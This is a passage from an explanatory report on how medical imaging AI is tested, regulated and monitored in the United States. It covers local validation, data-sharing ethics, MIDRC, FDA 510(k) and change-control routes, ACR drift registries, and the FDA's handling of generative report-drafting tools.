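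MASAI is a real example of the effect of prevalence, since fewer than 1% of the women in the AI group had cancer. A specificity of 98.5% would have produced roughly 790 false alarms alongside the 338 cancers, so only about three in ten women called back for more tests had the disease. That proportion is similar to the invented clinic's, although the specificity was far higher in MASAI.

The trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country. Its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the researchers did not record race or ethnicity. A hospital in the United States would have another reason for caution, because one radiologist usually reads each mammogram there, leaving no second reading to eliminate.

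### Testing at the hospital itself

The last step is a local test before use. A hospital runs the software on its own recent scans, or silently alongside normal work, and compares the output with the confirmed diagnoses. This is the only test that uses the hospital's own patients, scanners and protocols, and it costs much less than a trial. It can also help staff choose a setting, such as the cut-off. Pozzi and colleagues describe a model for locating recurrent head and neck cancer whose accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70% on new patients. Adjusting the cut-off raised it to 78%.

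A local test often includes too few patients with the disease to measure sensitivity precisely. If the clinic in the invented example checked all 1,000 patients, only 50 would have the disease. If the algorithm found 45 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. The test would expose a badly broken installation but could easily miss a moderate loss of performance, especially in a minority of patients who supplied only four or five of the cases. It also can't show whether patients end up healthier or whether the results will hold after the next scanner upgrade. A small hospital therefore still needs evidence from elsewhere, preferably from similar hospitals.

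The American College of Radiology offers some help through ACR Connect, which its chief executive, Dana Smetherman, describes in *ACR FY27 Congressional Testimony to House LHHS Subcommittee* as a platform that lets developers test algorithms at clinical sites while limiting the transfer of patient data. She says the network has more than 20,000 sites, but she was asking Congress for research money at the time, and the figure does not show how many sites have tested an algorithm.

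### Who may share a patient's images?

Larger and more varied image collections would help developers at every stage, but someone has to decide that hospitals may share the images. In March 2020, Langlotz and four Stanford colleagues, led by the radiologist David Larson, proposed an ethical framework for sharing them. They had presented early ideas in April 2019, the month before the road map appeared, at a summit whose co-sponsors included the ACR and the RSNA.

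RSNA's *Researchers Unveil Framework for Sharing Clinical Data in AI Era* (2020) explains the group's view that nobody truly owns clinical data once they have served their purpose in the patient's care, though people usually argue about whether the patient or the hospital owns them. The group holds that the data should then be a public good. Hospitals should remove all identifying details and make the data available for research and development, and everyone who receives them should take on the duty to protect patients.

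The most obvious objection to the framework is that researchers would not need each patient's permission, and patients would not necessarily be able to opt out. The authors respond that future patients benefit and that researchers look "through" the data at human disease, not "at" the individual. Requiring individual consent could also bring back the bias that sharing was supposed to reduce, because people who agree to share their records may differ from those who refuse. That is a reason to include as many people as possible, but it doesn't show that someone who objects strongly should be unable to opt out, since a few refusals would do little damage to a collection of millions of images.

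Removing a patient's name from the data does not always make an image anonymous. The framework gives the example of a CT scan that shows a necklace spelling out the patient's name. A recipient who found such an image would have to tell the hospital and discard the data as directed, and nobody would be allowed to try to re-identify a patient. These rules can be enforced only if someone can find out who broke them. Clinical Research News' *Clinical Data Sharing for AI* (2020) explains that the authors therefore wanted "wide" rather than public release, limited to users who identify themselves and accept responsibility.

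The authors opposed selling clinical data for profit, especially through exclusive deals, but would let companies profit from algorithms they built with the data. A company could also fund a hospital's research and receive data, provided that the money paid for the research. In practice, such a grant may be hard to tell from a purchase. Patients might also reasonably ask why their scans are a public good when their hospital has to pay for the product. The authors reply that the company earns its profit by doing the development work. That is a fair point, but it doesn't settle whether the hospitals and patients who supplied the data should get a better price.

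In 2021 an ACR workgroup that included Allen returned to privacy, consent and anonymisation in *Data Sharing of Imaging in an Evolving Health Care World* (Batlle, Dreyer and colleagues).

### The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center

Cost is an obstacle to sharing data, as well as ethics. Langlotz told Stanford HAI that his university had led the way in releasing diagnostic datasets free of charge, but that "it's expensive and it's not enough". The largest joint effort to spread that cost among the road map's sponsors is the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), which began in late summer 2020 in response to COVID-19. NIBIB funds it, the ACR and the RSNA lead it with the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, and the University of Chicago hosts it.

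The centre collects images from academic and community hospitals, removes identifying details, checks image quality and gives access to registered users who accept its terms. It keeps some of the images in a separate, non-public collection for validation and testing. Developers can train on anything they can download, deliberately or not, so an independent test requires images they have never had access to.

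University of Washington Bioengineering's *Paul Kinahan and cross-organizational team awarded ARPA-H funding* reports that the open collection holds more than 165,000 examinations from 70,000 patients, with about as many images awaiting release. By April 2024 the centre was already working on the project that this award supported, so the total in 2026 is probably higher. Smetherman testified that the ACR's COVID-19 registry alone collected more than 104,000 imaging studies for the centre. The RSNA had supplied over 30,000 examinations by June 2022, according to Imaging Technology News' *RSNA MIDRC Data Contribution Hits 30,000* (2022), which quotes Langlotz welcoming the collaboration.

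A large collection of COVID-19 chest scans is of limited use for testing liver tumour software. By June 2026 the centre was moving into cancer and other chronic diseases, and a grant from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, was to fund the addition of data from two sites abroad. The ACR is working with the National Cancer Institute to build a separate public repository for lung cancer screening. It is to hold images and clinical data from 15,000 patients at up to 15 US sites, including their socioeconomic status. Smetherman told Congress that no comprehensive dataset of this kind yet existed.

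The centre's federal funding after 2026 is less clear. OpenGrants' *Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) Year 3* lists a $15.04 million contract with the University of Chicago and a deadline of 20 August 2026. This is not an annual budget, since an NIH record under the same title shows $1.45 million for fiscal 2024. G2Xchange's *NIBIB Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center* (2026) records that the NIH asked in May 2026 which organisations could provide support services for the centre. The request suggests that the agency intended to keep the centre going, but it does not commit any money.

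### Training without pooling the images

Federated learning avoids some of the difficulty by moving the model instead of the images. A coordinator sends the same starting model to several hospitals. Each one trains it for a while on its own scans and sends back only the updated parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The coordinator averages them, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more scans, and sends the hospitals the new version. The cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

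The scans never leave the hospitals, which reduces the privacy risk and lets institutions take part even if they could not legally or politically release their images. An attacker can still sometimes reconstruct details of the training data from the model's parameters. The hospitals also have to label disease in the same way, and nobody can look through all the images together to spot mistakes. A large hospital can dominate the average, so a model trained at twenty sites may still work badly at one of them. Each hospital therefore needs to set aside some of its own scans to test the finished model.

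## Who should check imaging AI before and after it goes on sale?

The FDA has usually already allowed a company to sell an algorithm by the time a hospital tests it on its own scans. The road map's third priority covered checks both before and after the sale. It called for tools for validation and performance monitoring "to facilitate regulatory approval", according to the societies' release on Newswise. Regulators, companies and radiologists have since disagreed about how far monitoring can replace review before sale.

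### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines the route to market. Most imaging AI falls in the middle-risk class and takes the 510(k) route, which requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not make the new device less safe or effective. For example, the maker of a new nodule detector would compare it with an older one, but would not have to show that patients live longer.

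The De Novo route is for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The company must show that general rules, plus special controls written for that type of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device type, and later products can use the first one as their predicate in a 510(k). In February 2018 the agency used this route for ContaCT, a program that alerts specialists to a possible stroke on a CT scan.

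Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices. The company must prove safety and effectiveness directly, usually with clinical studies, rather than by comparison with an older product. The first software for detecting breast cancer on mammograms took this route in 1998. In 2020 the FDA moved that type of software to the middle risk class, so newer versions need only a 510(k).

Within each route, the evidence a company needs depends on what it says its product does. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* lists the critical parts of many applications: a description of the model, its data, nonclinical testing and a multi-reader multi-case study, in which several radiologists read multiple cases.

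### Software that changes, and hospitals that change

All three routes were designed for products that stay much the same. A company generally has to apply again if it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a neural network can alter millions of parameters, and the new version may do better on average but worse for one group of patients. Many companies therefore freeze the model before they sell it. This makes the product easier to review, but known weaknesses remain until the next application.

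The FDA deals with planned changes through the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release those changes without applying again.

The maker of a nodule detector might plan to retrain it each year on images from new CT scanners. It could promise to release a new version only if it found at least 90% of the nodules in a fixed test set and did no worse in any listed group of patients. If the maker changed the software to classify nodules as cancerous or not, the software would have a new purpose and fall outside the plan. The plan is useful only for changes that the maker can foresee, and the maker has to propose thresholds that reviewers will accept.

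A frozen algorithm can also become less accurate. When a hospital replaces a scanner, changes a protocol or starts to serve different patients, its images may no longer resemble those the developer used. This gradual decline is called performance drift. A change control plan may help a company correct the drift, but someone has to detect it first.

### How much can wait until after the sale?

Relying more on data from real use would get helpful software to patients sooner and reveal failures that a pre-sale test is likely to miss. Suppose an algorithm fails badly on one scan in 10,000, perhaps because of a rare implant. A test on 1,000 scans has about a 10% chance of including at least one such failure. Hospitals that together perform a million scans a year would see about 100 such failures in that time.

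Those 100 scans belong to patients, though, and nobody learns from the failures unless someone recognises and reports them. The FDA's main database for device problems, MAUDE, depends on complaints. In a letter to the agency, the American College of Radiology (2026) explained that this works poorly for imaging AI because a radiologist who disagrees with the software rarely interrupts work to file a complaint, and usually just writes the correct finding in the report. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags* reports that the FDA lacks the means to assess how models perform after it authorises them.

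Much of the work therefore falls to hospitals. The American College of Radiology noted that they receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. A large academic centre may be able to cover the cost, but a small practice will mostly have to trust the manufacturer. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors are responsible for making sure their products keep working well, but in her experience "that's not always happening".

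I think the case for monitoring is strong, but it is a case for adding it to pre-sale review.

 A pre-sale test can stop a bad product before it reaches anyone, whereas monitoring finds a failure only after patients have met it.

### The Lung-RADS Assist project

The ACR set out to build such a monitoring system before the road map workshop. In February 2018 the FDA-funded National Evaluation System for health Technology Coordinating Center (NESTcc) chose the ACR's Lung-RADS Assist as one of its first demonstration projects, according to Imaging Technology News' *NEST Program Names ACR Data Science Institute AI Use Case* (2018). Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital, the chief science officer of the ACR's Data Science Institute, led the project.

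NESTcc's *Lung-RADS Assist* lists three aims. The team would use existing ACR technology to collect validation data and test algorithms locally before they were allowed to go on sale. It would connect the algorithms to reporting software so that they produced standardised data in real clinics. Finally, it would send both the validation data and the events from real use to a national registry, which could report on one hospital or compare many.

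The project had two sites, Brigham & Women's and Massachusetts General. Four companies, Aidence, Enlitic, Infervision and Mindshare Medical, supplied algorithms, while GE Healthcare and Nuance supplied the workflow software. The ACR already ran a lung cancer screening registry, and hospitals sent it data because Medicare's payment rules required them to. The project could therefore add AI results to the data hospitals were already sending, much as in the lung nodule example from Allen's slides.

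Under this design, one registry would hold results from before and after approval, so a fall in performance would be easy to see. NESTcc's project page, which carries a 2026 copyright notice, lists no results. Lung-RADS Assist therefore shows what the ACR wanted to build, but not whether it worked. Both sites were also large Boston teaching hospitals, so even good results would not have shown whether a small practice could do the same.

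### Langlotz's position in 2021

Two years after the road map, Langlotz and five colleagues, led by David Larson, published a paper in the JACR on how regulators should evaluate diagnostic algorithms. They compared proposals from the FDA, the European Union and an international forum of device regulators. Larson, Rubin and Langlotz summarised the argument for policymakers in *Improving AI Software for Healthcare Diagnostics* (2021).

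Their main complaint was that regulators confuse an algorithm with the task it performs. Deciding what counts as pneumonia on a chest X-ray is separate from writing software that applies the definition. If each company chooses its own definition, two pneumonia detectors may be built to find different things, and nobody can compare them fairly. They wanted a body without conflicts of interest, perhaps a medical society, to define each task. A definition would include the medical purpose, the criteria and possible categories, instructions for labelling images, and examples and counterexamples. This resembles the road map's structured use case, but they wanted it to be a basis for regulation.

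They also proposed four phases of testing, modelled on drug development:

1. Feasibility: the algorithm works on a small test set under ideal conditions.
2. Capability: it works in a controlled setting that simulates real conditions, and a third party tests it on a reference dataset.
3. Effectiveness: it works in real clinics, including at each site that installs it.
4. Durability: it keeps working, and the developer uses new information to improve it.

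The 510(k) route compares a product with an older one to establish whether it is as good, while this scheme measures how well it does a defined task. That seems a better test, especially where the older product was mediocre. The scheme would also cost more, and the summary doesn't specify who would pay the third parties or the hospitals. Having medical societies write the definitions reduces the manufacturers' conflict of interest, but radiologists also have an interest in which tasks software performs.

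### How a registry detects drift

The American College of Radiology (ACR) introduced its monitoring registry, Assess-AI, in late 2024. Checking every AI result by hand would take too much of radiologists' time, so the registry uses the report the radiologist has to write anyway. According to the ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a hospital sends in the AI result, the report with identifying details removed, and data about the patient and scan. A large language model then answers a simple question about the report, such as whether the radiologist found bleeding in the brain. The registry compares this answer with the AI result and calculates how often they agree, a measure it calls concordance.

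Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, give the example of a scanner software upgrade after which the AI results agree less often with the radiology reports. Staff who filter the results by scanner and software version can see that the fall began with the upgrade. They can open the cases that disagree in a separate program, compare the images with the report and the AI result, and take the problem to the vendor. They can also compare their figures with those of other hospitals. All three authors hold posts at the ACR, and they present this as an illustration, not a measured success.

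Concordance can hide a large drop in sensitivity. A hospital might do 1,000 head CT scans a month, 50 of which show bleeding. The algorithm finds 45 of the 50 and raises 19 false alarms, so it agrees with accurate reports 97.6% of the time. After an upgrade, it finds only 30 and raises the same number of false alarms. Its sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 60%, but concordance has fallen only to 96.1%. Staff need to look separately at the scans with bleeding, or they could easily dismiss the change as chance.

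Agreement between the software and the radiologist also doesn't prove that either is right. If the software misses a bleed and the radiologist trusts it and misses the bleed too, the registry counts the case as a success. The ACR acknowledges that language models can also misread reports, so it calls their answers "surrogate ground truth."

The registry's listed fees range from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on how many radiologists and imaging locations an organisation has. Organisations new to the ACR's registries also pay a one-time $500 fee. These fees don't cover staff time spent investigating disagreements. The American College of Radiology (2026) lists twelve tasks that the registry can monitor, including detecting brain bleeding, collapsed lungs and spinal fractures. The list does not include lung nodules, the subject of Lung-RADS Assist.

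### Recognition for hospitals

ARCH-AI, which the ACR launched in mid-2024, recognises hospitals and practices that manage AI well. Participants need a governance group from several disciplines, an inventory of their AI tools, security checks, a process for choosing products and testing them locally, and ongoing monitoring. They are also expected to contribute data to Assess-AI. Coombs and colleagues explain that organisations attest to meeting the criteria, which are deliberately not prescriptive. The badge is therefore useful for showing that a hospital reports having a sensible process, but it gives little information about how accurate the hospital's algorithms are.

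Growth has been modest. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* counted 22 health systems with 965 facilities, and the American College of Radiology's *ACR 2025 impact report* counted 29 organisations. The first sites outside the United States earned recognition in 2026. The College told members in spring 2026 that its Assess-AI registry was "rapidly gaining traction", but gave no number of sites. It is therefore uncertain how far either programme had spread by the end of 2026.

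The ACR's council approved its practice parameter for imaging AI at the 2026 annual meeting in Washington. The college wrote the document with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, and it covers many of the same topics as ARCH-AI. Both guide practices in defining stop rules for when to switch an algorithm off. ACR practice parameters are professional guidance, not law, but the college wants this one to inform a future accreditation programme.

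### The petition to skip 510(k) review

In October 2025 the radiology AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some software from 510(k) review. The petition covered tools that detect or diagnose disease or move urgent scans up the queue. The exemption would let a company that already had clearance for such a tool sell others without a new application if it monitored them after sale, trained users and met other conditions. The company argued in *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI* that delays and costs were giving Americans less access to AI than people in other countries.

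In a pilot called the Software Precertification Program, the FDA had already tried trusting the developer instead of reviewing each product. The agency concluded in 2022 that it would need new legislation to go further.

The ACR proposed conditions in case the FDA granted the petition, but neither endorsed it nor rejected it outright. A company's earlier clearance should be for the same type of device and a relevant kind of scan, so that clearance for a chest X-ray detector would not exempt a chest CT detector. Companies should publish summaries of their monitoring plans and results, and sell exempt products only to sites that had contracted to take part in an independent national registry. The registry requirement would address the weakness of voluntary reporting, but the ACR stood to gain from it, because it offered its own registry, Assess-AI, as a suitable example.

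The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most of the more than 45 comments had opposed it. The agency's best evidence came from its own review of every 510(k) it had cleared over several years for one type of detection or diagnosis software. It had put every application on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or results, although many of the companies already had a clearance for similar software. This suggests that a company's experience with one product does not guarantee good testing of the next. The holds do not mean that the products were dangerous, and all of them eventually reached the market.

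The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice when software went wrong. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often can't tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The agency objected that companies would judge their own risks and write their own monitoring plans, with no mechanism for the FDA to evaluate them. It suggested change control plans as a better way to reduce repeat applications.

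### Who may sell software that drafts reports?

Report-drafting tools are harder to check, because a free-text draft can be wrong in far more ways than a box around a nodule. By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI, but none that used generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. The FDA can still clear a tool built on a foundation model. That month DeepHealth announced a 510(k) clearance for one that analyses chest X-rays, as Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reported. The tool marks four categories of finding and does not write the report, so testers can count its hits and misses.

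Several tools that draft radiology reports have received the FDA's breakthrough designation, which gives a company more contact with the agency and priority in review, but not permission to sell. Aidoc announced the designation in June 2026 for First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Harrison.ai announced its own in November. The company's release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), states that the product is for investigational use only and that just 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation. The American College of Radiology told its members that some US practices already use drafting models under the oversight of institutional review boards, the committees that protect people in research.

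On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. It proposed judging risk on two scales, how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Because nobody can test every possible output, the agency also suggested a "competency-based" assessment, loosely inspired by the way doctors qualify. A device would first be tested on benchmarks, and its performance would then be confirmed in clinical settings. The FDA also asked whether it might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, an exchange similar to the one in the 2019 road map.

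Developers were mostly welcoming. Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, told MedTech Dive that specific guidance would be helpful but not critical. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said many companies were keeping to administrative tools until the rules were clearer, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, supported using the two scales to guide how much evidence a device needs. It did not want them to become a new classification system, in which a small difference in description could bring a much heavier burden. It also preferred tests of specific tasks to broad claims of competence, a position close to that of Larson and Langlotz, who had wanted the task defined before any test.

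Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products, so an examination for software that acts like a doctor does not clearly belong to either. The discussion paper deliberately left open whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

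The ACR wants an independent registry to monitor drafting tools, and is working to extend Assess-AI to them. That will be harder than monitoring a detector, because a draft contains many findings and can't be checked with one yes-or-no question. The radiologist also starts from the AI's text, so the signed report is a less independent check on the software.
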